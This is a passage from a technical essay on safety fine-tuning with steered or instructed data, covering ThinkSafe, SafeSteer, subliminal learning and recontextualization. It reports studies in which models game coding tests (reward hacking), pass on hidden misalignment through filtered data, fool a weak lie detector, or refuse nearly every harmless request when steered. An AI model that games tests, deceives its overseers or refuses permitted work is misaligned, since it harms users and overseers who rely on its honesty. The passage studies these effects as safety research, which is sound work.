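The reward r was the guard's probability that an answer was safe. With the β of 0.04 used here, an answer rated 0.99 would have its weight multiplied by a factor about 9.5 times as large as one rated 0.90, so the target would favour whatever kind of refusal the guard is surest about. If r were instead 1 for every accepted answer and 0 for every rejected one, accepted answers would keep their native proportions and rejected answers would practically vanish. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group,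 which changes the balance between reward and penalty from prompt to prompt. The run is therefore not a clean test of p+, and a finite run needn't get close to its ideal target.

On-policy self-distillation, by contrast, deliberately trains the student toward the steered model. The student answers without the instruction, and a frozen copy that is given the instruction provides probabilities for every next token. Training then reduces the KL divergence from the student's probabilities to the copy's. Lee and colleagues report that ThinkSafe was safer, with comparable reasoning and roughly a tenth of the compute. To save time, they limited the student's answers to 4,096 tokens, which they expected to be enough for most.

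When the guard rejects almost nothing, both methods train the model toward nearly the same steered distribution. They differ in which model generates the text and in the direction of the divergence. Comparing them is useful for choosing a training method but cannot show whether a steered target is better or worse than a native one.

### What low perplexity can and cannot detect

The perplexities that Lee and colleagues measured on Qwen3-1.7B, 1.55 for steered data and 7.35 for STAR-1, do not isolate distortion. For data drawn from q+, the average negative log-probability of a whole answer is

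−Σ q+(y) log p(y) = H(q+) + KL(q+‖p) = H(q+) − log α_p + KL(q+‖p+),

where H(q+) is the entropy of the data, a measure of their variety.

Only the last term is distortion, and it is usually tiny compared with the total. A perplexity of 1.55 means an average log loss of 0.438 nats per token, or 219 nats for a 500-token answer. Steering B had a KL(q+‖p+) of 0.38 nats, and removing that much distortion from 500-token answers would lower the perplexity from 1.550 to 1.549. A divergence of 20 nats would mean that a typical steered answer is hundreds of millions of times more likely under q+ than under p+. Removing even that much while keeping the entropy fixed would lower the perplexity only to about 1.49.

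For STAR-1, a perplexity of 7.35 gives a total log loss of almost 1,000 nats over 500 tokens. If the teacher's text had an entropy of 0.7 nats per token, that would account for 350 of the total. The remaining 650 or so would come from divergence from the student, about three times the steered total of 219.

But perplexity did not predict the damage to reasoning on Qwen3-1.7B. Its reasoning score was 65.02 after training on STAR-1 and 64.39 after ThinkSafe. STAR-1 has far fewer examples, which may have limited the damage, and training on SafeChain's 40,000 examples lowered the score to 60.93.

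Sampling at a lower temperature makes data less varied, which can lower their perplexity under the model even as their distribution moves farther from the model's. Lee and colleagues generated answers at a temperature of 0.6 with truncation, and fine-tuning fits the model's untempered probabilities to those answers. Suppose a model chooses between two openings with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Ordinary samples have a perplexity of 1.84 under the model. At a temperature of 0.6, the split becomes 80–20 and the perplexity falls to 1.69, although the data's KL divergence from the model rises from zero to 0.03.

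The narrowing can happen a second time when the trained model is sampled. A model that fits the 80–20 data perfectly reproduces that split at temperature 1, but sampling at temperature 0.6 gives 91–9. The rarer opening falls from 20% of the training data to 9% of the answers users see, without any steering or filtering. A comparison of steered and unsteered data needs to use the same temperature and truncation for both, or it will mix this effect with the effect of the steering instruction.

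A variant of ThinkSafe avoids part of the problem. On harmless prompts only, Lee and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that trains the model to match the original model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the sampled token. On Qwen3-0.6B, the safety average improved from 29.6 to 26.4 (lower is better) and the reasoning score rose to 45.5, level with GRPO. This may be partly because the variant stops the trained model from sharpening its token probabilities on harmless prompts, but full probabilities also carry more information per token than a single sample does.

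### Activation-steered data for classifiers

Perplexity cannot distinguish closeness from lack of variety, but Deshpande and colleagues measured variety directly as they changed the strength of activation steering. They steered two OLMo-2 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a supplied document. For each of these faults, they computed steering vectors in four ways from 128 contrasting pairs, tried ten strengths, and generated 256-token answers to 100 prompts.

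As expected, stronger steering produced the fault more reliably and made the text less coherent. It also made the answers more alike. The researchers measured variety across a set of answers by how poorly the set compresses, since repeated phrases compress well. Variety fell steeply with steering strength in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, with correlations as strong as −0.93. It rose only for sycophancy in the smaller model.

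Vocabulary variety within a single answer fell less, and it barely changed for toxicity and unfaithfulness. A reader who checked steered answers one at a time could easily miss the loss, and so could a safety guard, which also evaluates each answer separately.

Stronger steering also mostly shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and lengthened the larger model's, so even the direction of the change in length is hard to predict for a new model.

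Deshpande and colleagues then tested the data by training Mistral-7B to detect each fault. They replaced the faulty examples in the original training set with either steered examples or ones that OLMo-2-7B wrote in response to a prompt. The table gives the AUROC on real test answers. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random faulty answer above a random sound one, so 0.5 is chance.

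| Fault | Original data | Prompted data | Best steered data (all layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Steering strength made a large difference. With the difference-of-averages vector, the usual choice for a refusal direction, the hallucination classifier scored 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 and 0.653 at 0.7. For unfaithfulness, a rescaled version of the same vector worked best at 0.7 and was worse at both ends of the range. Steering all layers beat prompting in 29 of 112 runs, and 19 of those 29 were for unfaithfulness. Steering one layer beat prompting in 12 of 24 runs, all for unfaithfulness.

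Steering success was a poor predictor of how useful the data was. Across 28 runs per fault, the success score correlated with AUROC at −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. Combining success with coherence gave correlations of +0.38 and −0.05, and adding a measure of varied phrasing raised these to +0.43 and +0.27. Measuring variety therefore modestly improves predictions of which data will be useful. Steering strength changed success, coherence and variety together, so these correlations cannot show how much of the damage came from lost variety.

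For safety data, a developer who chooses the steering strength with the highest acceptance rate would be selecting only for success, without considering how varied the answers are. Retrying failed prompts with progressively stronger steering, a common remedy that López-Ávila and colleagues used, could make this worse. If refusals respond to steering as these faults did, the hardest prompts would get the least varied answers.

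Unlike the refusal pipeline, this experiment had no acceptance filter, so weakly steered answers that lacked the fault stayed in the data. It also trained a classifier, which learns to separate two kinds of text, whereas a fine-tuned model learns to reproduce the text itself, including its proportions. A narrow set of examples could therefore be enough to train a classifier but still be harmful in fine-tuning. The original data came from other sources, so the gap between 0.944 and 0.781 for sycophancy does not measure how far steering moved OLMo's answers from its native ones.

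### Distilling a steered teacher on the student's own answers

SafeSteer, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps activation steering but does not train on text the steered model wrote. The student answers 100 harmful prompts without steering, eight times each. At every token of these answers, a steered copy of the original model gives its next-token probabilities, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. SafeSteer does not filter the answers, safe or unsafe, because they only provide contexts for comparing the two models.

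The comparison covers only 50 "safety tokens". To find them, Li and colleagues had the steered copy refuse 160 harmless requests and looked at the first five or seven tokens of each refusal. At each position, the 200 tokens whose probability steering had raised most each received a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes formed the list. A list built from only the first position holds words such as "Sorry", while one built from seven positions also contains words that give reasons, such as "illegal" and "unethical".

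On average over seven benchmarks, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B and from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B. It fell less for the Llama models, from 5.26% to 4.06% at 3 billion parameters and from 3.75% to 3.54% at 8 billion. General ability hardly changed in tests where the models always chose the most probable token.

With sampling at temperature 1, however, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's general score fell from 60.08 to 55.63, and its math benchmark score fell from 35.4 to 23.8. Always choosing the top token hides any change in token probabilities that leaves their ranking intact, so tests for distortion should use sampling.

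The steered copies would have been terrible models to imitate in full. They refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 harmless requests, often for reasons unrelated to the request. When asked who Larry Page is, one steered Llama declined to give guidance on hacking or fraud. Another model's steered copy warned that cleaning a showerhead could harm the user's health. If steering produces stock reasons regardless of the prompt, refusals of harmful requests may use the same reasons. A guard would accept those refusals because the reasons would seem appropriate there.

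The students did not inherit this. They refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before training. The small amount of training probably helped, and so, I suspect, did a property of the loss that Li and colleagues do not discuss. For a safety token with probability s under the student and t under the steered copy, the loss is

s log(s/t), with slope log(s/t) + 1.

Each listed token's term in the loss is lowest when the student's probability s equals t/e, about 37% of the steered probability t, rather than when s = t. In an ordinary KL divergence, the requirement that all probabilities sum to one would move the minimum back to t. Here, tokens outside the list can take up the remaining probability without affecting the loss. At the minimum, the student therefore matches the steered proportions among the 50 tokens but gives each only about 37% of its steered probability,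 and the loss does not constrain how the student distributes the rest.

Two variations made the student copy more of the steered distribution, and both lowered general scores. Applying the loss to the whole vocabulary, which makes the steered copy the full target, lowered the average of a mathematics and a coding benchmark from 44.92 to 41.05 on the smaller Llama, and from 32.02 to 26.70 with sampling at a temperature of 1. On Qwen3-4B the drop was half a point or less. Rescaling the 50 probabilities to sum to one made three of the four models safer but reduced every model's general score, by up to 4.76 points. These results suggest that adopting more of a steered distribution can damage abilities unrelated to refusal. Both variations used unfiltered activation steering, so the damage could be smaller after filtering.

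Li and colleagues also compared steered copies with copies given a general system prompt to behave safely. Harmful requests succeeded against the prompted copies 0.69% to 4.46% of the time and almost never against the steered ones. For the smaller Llama, every success against the prompted copy came from one benchmark, SORRY-Bench, which uses its own scoring model instead of Llama-Guard. A difference in what that scorer accepts may partly explain the prompt's apparent weakness there. The prompt was also much vaguer than an instruction to refuse a specific request, so the result doesn't show that activation steering works better than ThinkSafe's method. The comparison also covers only how often the copies refuse, not how they refuse.

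### Attributing the gain

These experiments measure how a complete recipe affects benchmark scores. ThinkSafe provides strong evidence that steering a model, filtering its answers and training on them makes it safer on these benchmarks, usually with little loss of reasoning ability. But the recipe differs in several ways from training the model on its own unsteered answers. It keeps hard prompts that the unsteered baseline discarded, probably lets fewer unsafe answers past the guard, and replaces p+ with q+ as the training target. It is therefore unclear from the scores how much of the gain comes from the changed target, or whether that change helped at all. The hard prompts might account for the entire gain, and the distorted target might even have reduced it.

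Researchers could answer part of this without new training by using the data that Lee and colleagues released. The data has one answer per prompt, which is too few to estimate V but enough to estimate the average of KL(q+‖p+) over prompts. That average equals the average of log w minus the average of log m. Scoring the released refusals with and without the instruction would give log w.

The remaining unknown is m, which cannot exceed 1/α_p. If the unsteered model passed the guard at least once in a thousand draws on every prompt, log m could be at most 6.9. An average log w of 30 would then imply a divergence of at least 23 per answer. If steering had also raised acceptance on every prompt, an average of 3 would imply a divergence of at most about 3. Either average would bound how far the target had moved, but finding out whether the move made the model better or worse would still require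 a training run on native answers to the same prompts.

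## Experiments in which filtered data still carries the effect of a prompt

A matched test of steering would train one copy of a model on accepted answers written with steering and another copy on accepted answers to the same prompts written without it. Researchers studying subliminal learning have run this comparison, but for traits such as a fondness for owls rather than for refusals.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) to give a model a strong preference for owls. This teacher model wrote sequences of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". A filter kept only completions that matched a strict format, so none could mention an owl. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the accepted numbers without the owl prompt and asked it questions such as what its favourite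 animal was.

The control student trained on numbers that the original model had written without a system prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the journal version, students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

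Let p be the original model, q the model with the owl prompt, and S the set of well-formed number sequences. If the steering ratio w were constant on S, q+ would equal p+, so both students would have trained on samples from the same distribution and would differ only by chance. The gap of almost 50 points suggests that w varied among the sequences the filter accepted. Cloud and colleagues did not compute w, so this is an interpretation of their result. The alternative is that the filter kept a different mix of prompts for the two teachers, but that seems unlikely to have caused a preference for owls.

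Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with teachers that wrote code instead of numbers, and with misaligned teachers, which tend to give harmful answers. When a misaligned teacher wrote numbers, the filter also removed those with bad associations, such as 666. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step reasoning, and the filter kept only correct answers with aligned reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is the most like safety data because it uses long reasoning and a filter based on content.

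### Could the filter have missed something?

Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had let through any reference to the trait. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples of the data in a model's prompt, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably found the trait.

Better evidence comes from changing the student. A GPT-4.1 nano student picked up the trait from numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, but a Qwen2.5 student did not. If the numbers had a meaning related to owls, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

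A filter that looks at one answer at a time may be unable to detect this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that KL(q+‖p+) is 0.01 for each number sequence, which corresponds to a V of about 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most 0.07, so even a perfect classifier could tell which of the two models generated a single sequence at most 53.5% of the time. But fine-tuning uses all the sequences. Over 10,000 of them, the dataset size used in later replications, the expected log-likelihood ratio adds up to 100 nats, which is enough to identify the teacher almost with certainty.

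The example also shows that V measures changes only on the prompts in the dataset. A divergence of 0.01 means that, on those prompts, the share of accepted answers with any given property can change by at most seven percentage points. A small V therefore guarantees that the training target has barely moved, but it doesn't limit how much the trained model's behaviour can change on other questions, such as one about favourite animals.

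### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small gradient descent step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher. The result holds for prompts on any topic, but it requires the teacher and student to have started from the same parameters.

A simplified version for squared error shows why. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + εd, where d is the direction in which the teacher has changed and ε is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by approximately εJd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student in the direction εJᵀJd. The inner product of that step with d is

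ε dᵀJᵀJd = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, and it points at least partly along that change whenever the two models' outputs on x differ. This holds whether or not x is related to the trait. If the models started from different parameters, the difference between them is not small and the approximation fails, which fits the result with Qwen2.5.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any digit images or on the outputs that represent digit classes.

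The theorem covers one small step, not a full fine-tuning run on sampled text, and it doesn't specify how far the student moves. It also doesn't directly cover a prompted teacher, which has exactly the same parameters as the student, so d is zero. Activation steering is closer to the case it covers, because adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is equivalent to changing a bias term in that layer. An activation-steered model is therefore the original model with slightly different parameters. Later work suggests that a prompt can act in much the same way.

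### How numbers can encode a preference

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises two early explanations that attribute the transfer to particular tokens. The first is based on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Masking those positions during training removes most of the transfer. The second is based on entanglement between tokens. Raising the probability of "owl" in a model also raises that of "087", and putting "087" in the prompt can make the model favour owls.

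The quantity w is a product of one ratio per token. At most positions in a number sequence, the owl prompt presumably changes little, so the ratio is near 1. Divergence tokens are the few positions where the prompt changes the model's choice, and they account for most of the variation in w.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tests a similar idea with one token. A teacher strongly favours that token, and a student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every other token on meaningless prompts. On neutral prompts, the student's probability of giving the omitted token still averaged 0.51 for a Pythia model and 0.62 for a Qwen model. This resembles filtering on a very small scale. The proportions among the remaining tokens still reflect the omitted one, and learning them makes the student likely to produce it.

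Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked inside the models instead. They averaged the difference in the teacher's activations with a trait prompt and with a neutral prompt, which gave a steering vector for the trait. They then tested whether this vector accounted for the transfer:

- When they left the prompt in place but removed the vector's component from the teacher's activations, the teacher's numbers lost nearly all of their effect on students.
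- When they took the prompt away and steered the teacher with the vector alone, its numbers still passed on the trait.
- Training shifted the student's activations in a closely aligned direction. Undoing the shift along that direction removed over half of the student's trait-related behaviour.

So for these traits, prompt steering and activation steering affect the data in much the same way. Blank and colleagues also found that a trait transfers only if its vector can steer the model. Of 16 animals, four had vectors that never changed the model's stated favourite, and none of those four transferred.

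They then trained students on numbers from teachers steered towards styles such as happiness, Shakespearean English and concision. Students picked up a style when the vector could produce it in ordinary text. Random vectors, which have no recognisable trait to pass on, still left a measurable trace in the student's activations. If the effect of a style vector can survive in lists of numbers, it would be surprising if a push towards curt refusals left no trace in the refusals themselves.

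### When the transfer fails

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions a parameter update can use. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), faded at higher ones, and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended heavily on context. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and varied the system prompt in training and in testing. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf, at a LoRA rank of 32. Before fine-tuning, it was 8.9%.

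| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

When the training and test prompts differ, the numbers depend mostly on the test prompt and hardly at all on the training prompt. A student that shows a preference for wolves when told it is ChatGPT almost never mentions them when told it is Qwen. Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the name itself. Applying the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect, and applying it everywhere except that word removed most of it.

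This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass a trait from one model to another, but it is not very reassuring for safety data. Lee and colleagues trained ThinkSafe's models with LoRA. Developers also normally train and deploy a model with the same chat format, and often the same system prompt, so the contexts will match. Nief and colleagues found that the chat format's markers could be enough shared context when the system prompt was empty.

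*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) suggests that the claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA is too strong. Morgulis and Hewitt replaced the teacher's prompt with a vector trained to make the model give a chosen answer. They tested four models on nine animals and eight longer phrases, such as "AI is superior to humans". All four models showed meaningful transfer with steered teachers, including under full fine-tuning, whereas only Qwen2.5-7B did with prompted teachers. The steered teachers also passed on traits under plain stochastic gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found insufficient, although this took a search over training settings. The longer phrases became more probable but remained unlikely.

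That experiment used the largest steering strength that still gave well-formed numbers. A developer who turns up activation steering for as long as the answers keep passing the guard follows the same rule. But the vectors in *Subliminal Steering* were trained towards a target answer, whereas the usual refusal direction is a difference of averages, so the results may overstate the effect of ordinary refusal steering.

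Morgulis and Hewitt also recovered the vector from the data. They froze the original model and trained a single new vector to make the steered numbers more probable. The new vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the teacher's. When they added it to the model on neutral prompts, a second language model could accurately describe the hidden trait from the answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) instead searches for text that explains what a dataset will teach, and its method was much less reliable when the teacher was activation-steered than when it was prompted. A developer who generated the data has an easier task, because they have both p and q and can compute w directly.

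The prompt that produced the data may not be enough to predict what a student will learn from them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer among 30 favourite colours and found that a student can move further towards a related trait than towards the teacher's own trait. Testing a student only for the trait in the prompt could therefore miss the largest change.

### Honest code written under a prompt to game the tests

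The number experiments use a filter that has almost nothing to do with the trait. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested a setup much closer to the safety pipeline, in which the filter rejects exactly the behaviour that the prompt encourages.

GPT-4o-mini received coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to game them by writing special code for the incorrect case. A system prompt told the model to do this if necessary and warned that it would get no reward if it failed a test. With this prompt, the model gamed the tests in 28% of its answers.

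The researchers drew ten answers per problem to find honest ones, and discarded any gamed solutions that remained. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by a solution. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples with the system prompt removed. On new problems from the same task, the trained model gamed the tests significantly more often than before training, even though every solution it had trained on was honest.

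A control model trained with the system prompt left in place gamed the tests less than before. The researchers also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers.

| Model trained | Gaming after training with the prompt removed | Gaming after training with the prompt kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Higher than before training | Lower than before training |
| GPT-4o | Higher than before training | Lower than with the prompt removed |
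| GPT-4.1-mini | Lower, from a high initial rate | Lower still |
| GPT-4.1 | Lower, from a high initial rate | Lower still |

In every model, removing the prompt led to more gaming than keeping it. But the control, which keeps the prompt, trains a model to write honest code immediately after an instruction to cheat, and that may discourage gaming more than training on honest answers to a plain request would. The clearest evidence that the removed prompt mattered is therefore that gaming rose above its starting rate in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For the two GPT-4.1 models, the only evidence is the difference from the control.

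Training on honest answers with the prompt removed produced nearly as much gaming as training on only gamed answers with the prompt kept. This striking result deserves less weight because a model trained with the prompt kept could learn to game the tests only in cases where it was told to. When Azarbal and colleagues removed the prompt from the gamed answers too, training on them produced the most gaming of all.

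### Were the accepted answers really honest?

Missed cheating is unlikely to explain the effect. A language model judged whether each solution was honest. With only 146 examples, the researchers could check many by hand, and they found and removed two or three special-cased solutions that the judge had missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model reasoned about a problem and then picked one of two programs. That version needed no judge because the correct choice was known in advance.

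The filter judged only the final solutions, so it did not remove reasoning about the tests. In the training data, 50% of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as incorrect. One trace, for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, identified a test that wrongly expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0. It discussed adding a condition to work around the error, then gave the correct one-line solution. Most traces were less suspicious. The researchers drew ten at random and judged two suspicious and one borderline.

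Azarbal and colleagues point out that this is not purely subliminal learning, because the data contain explicit discussion of tests and the effect also appeared in models other than the one that wrote the data. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini, which showed the largest increase, might also show a subliminal effect. Training on the code without the reasoning would help to separate this effect from that of the visible reasoning. If the extra gaming disappeared, the visible reasoning would be responsible.

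Filtering could also affect the results by removing the problems that the model games most often. Sampling ten answers per problem makes this less likely. Even if the model gamed a problem 90% of the time, ten draws would include an honest answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The control used the same filtered answers, so the mix of problems can't explain its lower rate of gaming.

### The steering ratio among honest answers

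The experiment fits the idea that w varied widely inside the accepted set. The prompt presumably made honest answers that dwell on the tests more common relative to honest answers that simply solve the problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the unprompted model's honest answers mention tests 20% of the time, compared with the 50% in the training data. Then w/m is 2.5 for answers that mention tests and 0.625 for the others, and

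V = 0.2 × (2.5 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.625 − 1)² = 0.45 + 0.11 = 0.56.

This interpretation has less support here than it does for the number sequences. Azarbal and colleagues did not report w or compare their student with one trained on honest answers written without the prompt. That comparison would show directly whether q+ leads to more gaming than p+.

If the interpretation is right, it also helps explain why the models moved in different directions. As before, the divergence of the training data from a model without the prompt is −log α_p plus KL(q+‖p+), where α_p is now that model's rate of honest answers. (For the three models that didn't write the data, q+ is still GPT-4o-mini's distribution.) The first term pushes the model towards honesty, and the second covers everything else about the accepted answers. The first term is large for a model that often games the tests and small for one that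 seldom does, in which case an increased focus on tests can outweigh it. The two GPT-4.1 models started with high rates of gaming, and those rates fell.

Fitting the data perfectly would have eliminated gaming, whatever the value of V. The earlier bound limits a trained model's rate of rejected answers to 1 − e^(−δ), where δ is its fitting error on the same distribution of prompts. A student that still games the tests in 20% of answers must have a δ of at least 0.22. The increase in gaming thus comes from partial learning, in which the student picks up the way of thinking in the examples faster than it learns the rule that every solution is honest. More training or more data might reverse the increase. Safety fine-tuning also stops well short of a perfect fit, so the same could happen there.

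A stricter filter that rejects reasoning that mentions tests would remove the most visible part of the distortion, though it would also reject harmless mentions. But Cloud and colleagues filtered reasoning for signs of misalignment, and their students became misaligned anyway. Filtering the reasoning should help most with the part of the effect that transfers between different models. A student that shares its base model with the teacher could still learn from differences that no reader would notice.

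### What this implies for refusal instructions

None of these experiments used an instruction to refuse, but a follow-up by several of the same researchers provides some evidence about a well-meant instruction. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to be honest while it wrote its answers, then left the instruction out when they updated the model. The training reward favoured lies that a weak lie detector missed. Models trained this way did better on a corrected reward, which gave deceptive answers nothing, than models sampled and trained with the same prompt throughout. The effect of a well-meant instruction can evidently outlast the instruction too. But the deceptive answers were scored, not filtered out, so the improvement may simply come from having more honest answers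 in the data, and the result doesn't isolate variation of w among accepted answers.

The most relevant result for refusals comes from Lee and colleagues. When they changed the wording of the instruction, the resulting student models differed in safety, even though all the training data had passed the guard. Again, there was no control trained on native accepted answers.

Work on mechanisms gives a reason to expect transfer. Blank and colleagues found that traits transfer when their vectors steer the model effectively. Refusal vectors are very effective, since the copies that Li and colleagues steered refused nearly every harmless request. Hidden transfer depends most on the teacher and student being related, and with self-generated data they are the same model. A teacher from an unrelated model family would be safer in this respect, although its answers would introduce visible differences.

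The developer wants some of this transfer, because the data is meant to make the model refuse without the instruction. The risk is that the model also learns whatever else the instruction implies. ThinkSafe's instruction begins by stating that the prompt is harmful, and a student that learned to act as if that sentence were always present would refuse harmless requests. Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rarely did so on XSTest, but their data also included ordinary answers to harmless prompts, which would work against this tendency and could be hiding it.

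A more sensitive experiment would use the design of the number studies. The model would answer harmless questions, such as arithmetic problems, with the refusal instruction in its prompt, and a filter would remove every answer that refuses or mentions harm. One student would train on the remaining answers, without the instruction in its training prompts. Another would train on answers the model wrote to the same questions without the instruction. If the first student then refused more requests than the second, or refused them in a different style, the instruction would have affected even the answers that contain no refusals.

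## Training methods that adopt the steered distribution as their target

In the experiments on hidden transfer, a departure from p+ counts as a fault, but many developers steer a model because they dislike the answers it gives without steering. Among safe distributions, p+ is the closest to the old model, but that model needed safety training, so closeness to it doesn't measure how good a refusal is. A guard that checks only for harm rates a curt refusal and a reasoned one the same, so under p+, how often users get each kind depends on how often the old model produced it.

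Let u(y) be a score for the quality of an accepted answer. With u as the reward, the ideal target from the GRPO comparison, restricted to S, is

r(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(u(y)/β).

Scoring some accepted answers above others therefore gives a target other than p+. Since q+ is proportional to p × w on S, it is the best target for the score β log w.

q+ is the right target if log w is a score the developer would endorse. Under steering B, w is six times larger for curt refusals than for refusals with reasons, so training on those data makes sense only for a developer who prefers curt refusals by β log 6, or about 1.8β.

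### How developers generate answers under guidance

Several published methods generate answers under guidance, then train on those answers with the guidance removed, without trying to recover p+. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model criticises and rewrites its own answers. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the prompt includes written safety policies. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to base models, before any instruction tuning.

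| Source | Guidance | Filter | Removed before training | Implied target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | A prompt for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | None | The prompt | q |
| *Constitutional AI* | Instructions to criticise and revise a draft | None in the supervised stage | The draft, critiques and instructions | The distribution of revised answers |
| OpenAI | The safety policy for that category of request | A reward model that can read the policy | The policy text | q+, until reinforcement learning moves it |
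| Zhao and colleagues | A safety label, notes on any jailbreak strategy, and a reference answer | A judge of coherence, accuracy and quality | The label, notes and reference answer | The best-scoring part of q+ |

Deliberative alignment is the clearest case in which p+ would be the wrong goal. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness without safety data. The model writes reasoning that refers to the relevant policy in its prompt, and fine-tuning is supposed to teach it to recall the policy unaided. The starting model's native answers would presumably almost never cite the policy, so w would be very large for answers that do, and correcting with weights of 1/w would remove what the data are meant to teach.

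The steered target did not make the final model refuse too much. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless prompts. But adopting the target doesn't guarantee that a model will match it. Some unsafe behaviour remains after this kind of training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces it to the base model.

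Constitutional AI also changed which acceptable answers the model gave. The revised answers were rarely evasive, and the model engaged with sensitive topics. Anthropic (2023) later wrote in a memo that models trained this way often explain why they refuse.

Measuring the steering ratio is harder for revised answers because the probability of a revision is an average over every draft and critique that could have led to it. A developer can easily score a revision given the actual draft and critique behind it, but the average log ratio then overstates KL(q‖p) by the mutual information between the revision and the text before it.

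Zhao and colleagues split generation into two steps. The base model first writes a structured document that covers the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. For a prompt that tries to steal credentials, the document might suggest legitimate account recovery. The model then writes its reasoning and answer, given that document and the reference answer. Qwen3-32B scores the candidates from 1 to 5, and the researchers keep the best one that passes every required check and scores at least 4.

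Choosing the best candidate can favor some safe answers over others, which a harm-only guard can't do. Suppose a judge ranks refusals with reasons first, redirections second and curt refusals last, and the developer keeps the better of two accepted answers. Steering B's share of curt refusals falls from 60% to 36%, and its share of refusals with reasons rises from 30% to 51%. If the two answers come from p+ instead, curt refusals fall from 20% to 4% and refusals with reasons rise from 60% to 84%. A good judge helps with either source, but steering in the wrong direction still makes the result much worse.

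The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 30.4% to 8.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8-billion-parameter one. General scores rose, from 29.8 to 58.6 for the smaller model. Base models have had no instruction tuning, so much of that rise probably comes from learning to answer questions in the expected form.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline close to deliberative alignment. The pipeline evolves short safety specifications for combinations of domain and task, uses them to synthesise answers that include deliberation about safety, and then validates and filters the results. The prompts, in English and Korean, include harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

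*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, describes translating a public safety dataset into Arabic and adding safe answers to harmful prompts that native speakers had written. The developers set aside 27 of about 5,800 items because reviewers could not agree on them. For the translated part, the target is neither p+ nor q+, since the answers came from the public dataset. Safety data made up about 0.22% of the tokens in the final fine-tuning run.

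### Recontextualization

Context distillation deletes the guidance before training. Recontextualization, which Azarbal, Ivanov and colleagues tested with dishonest answers, replaces it with a different prompt. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then attaches those answers to a prompt more tolerant of misbehaviour and uses reinforcement learning to train the model as though it had answered the second prompt.

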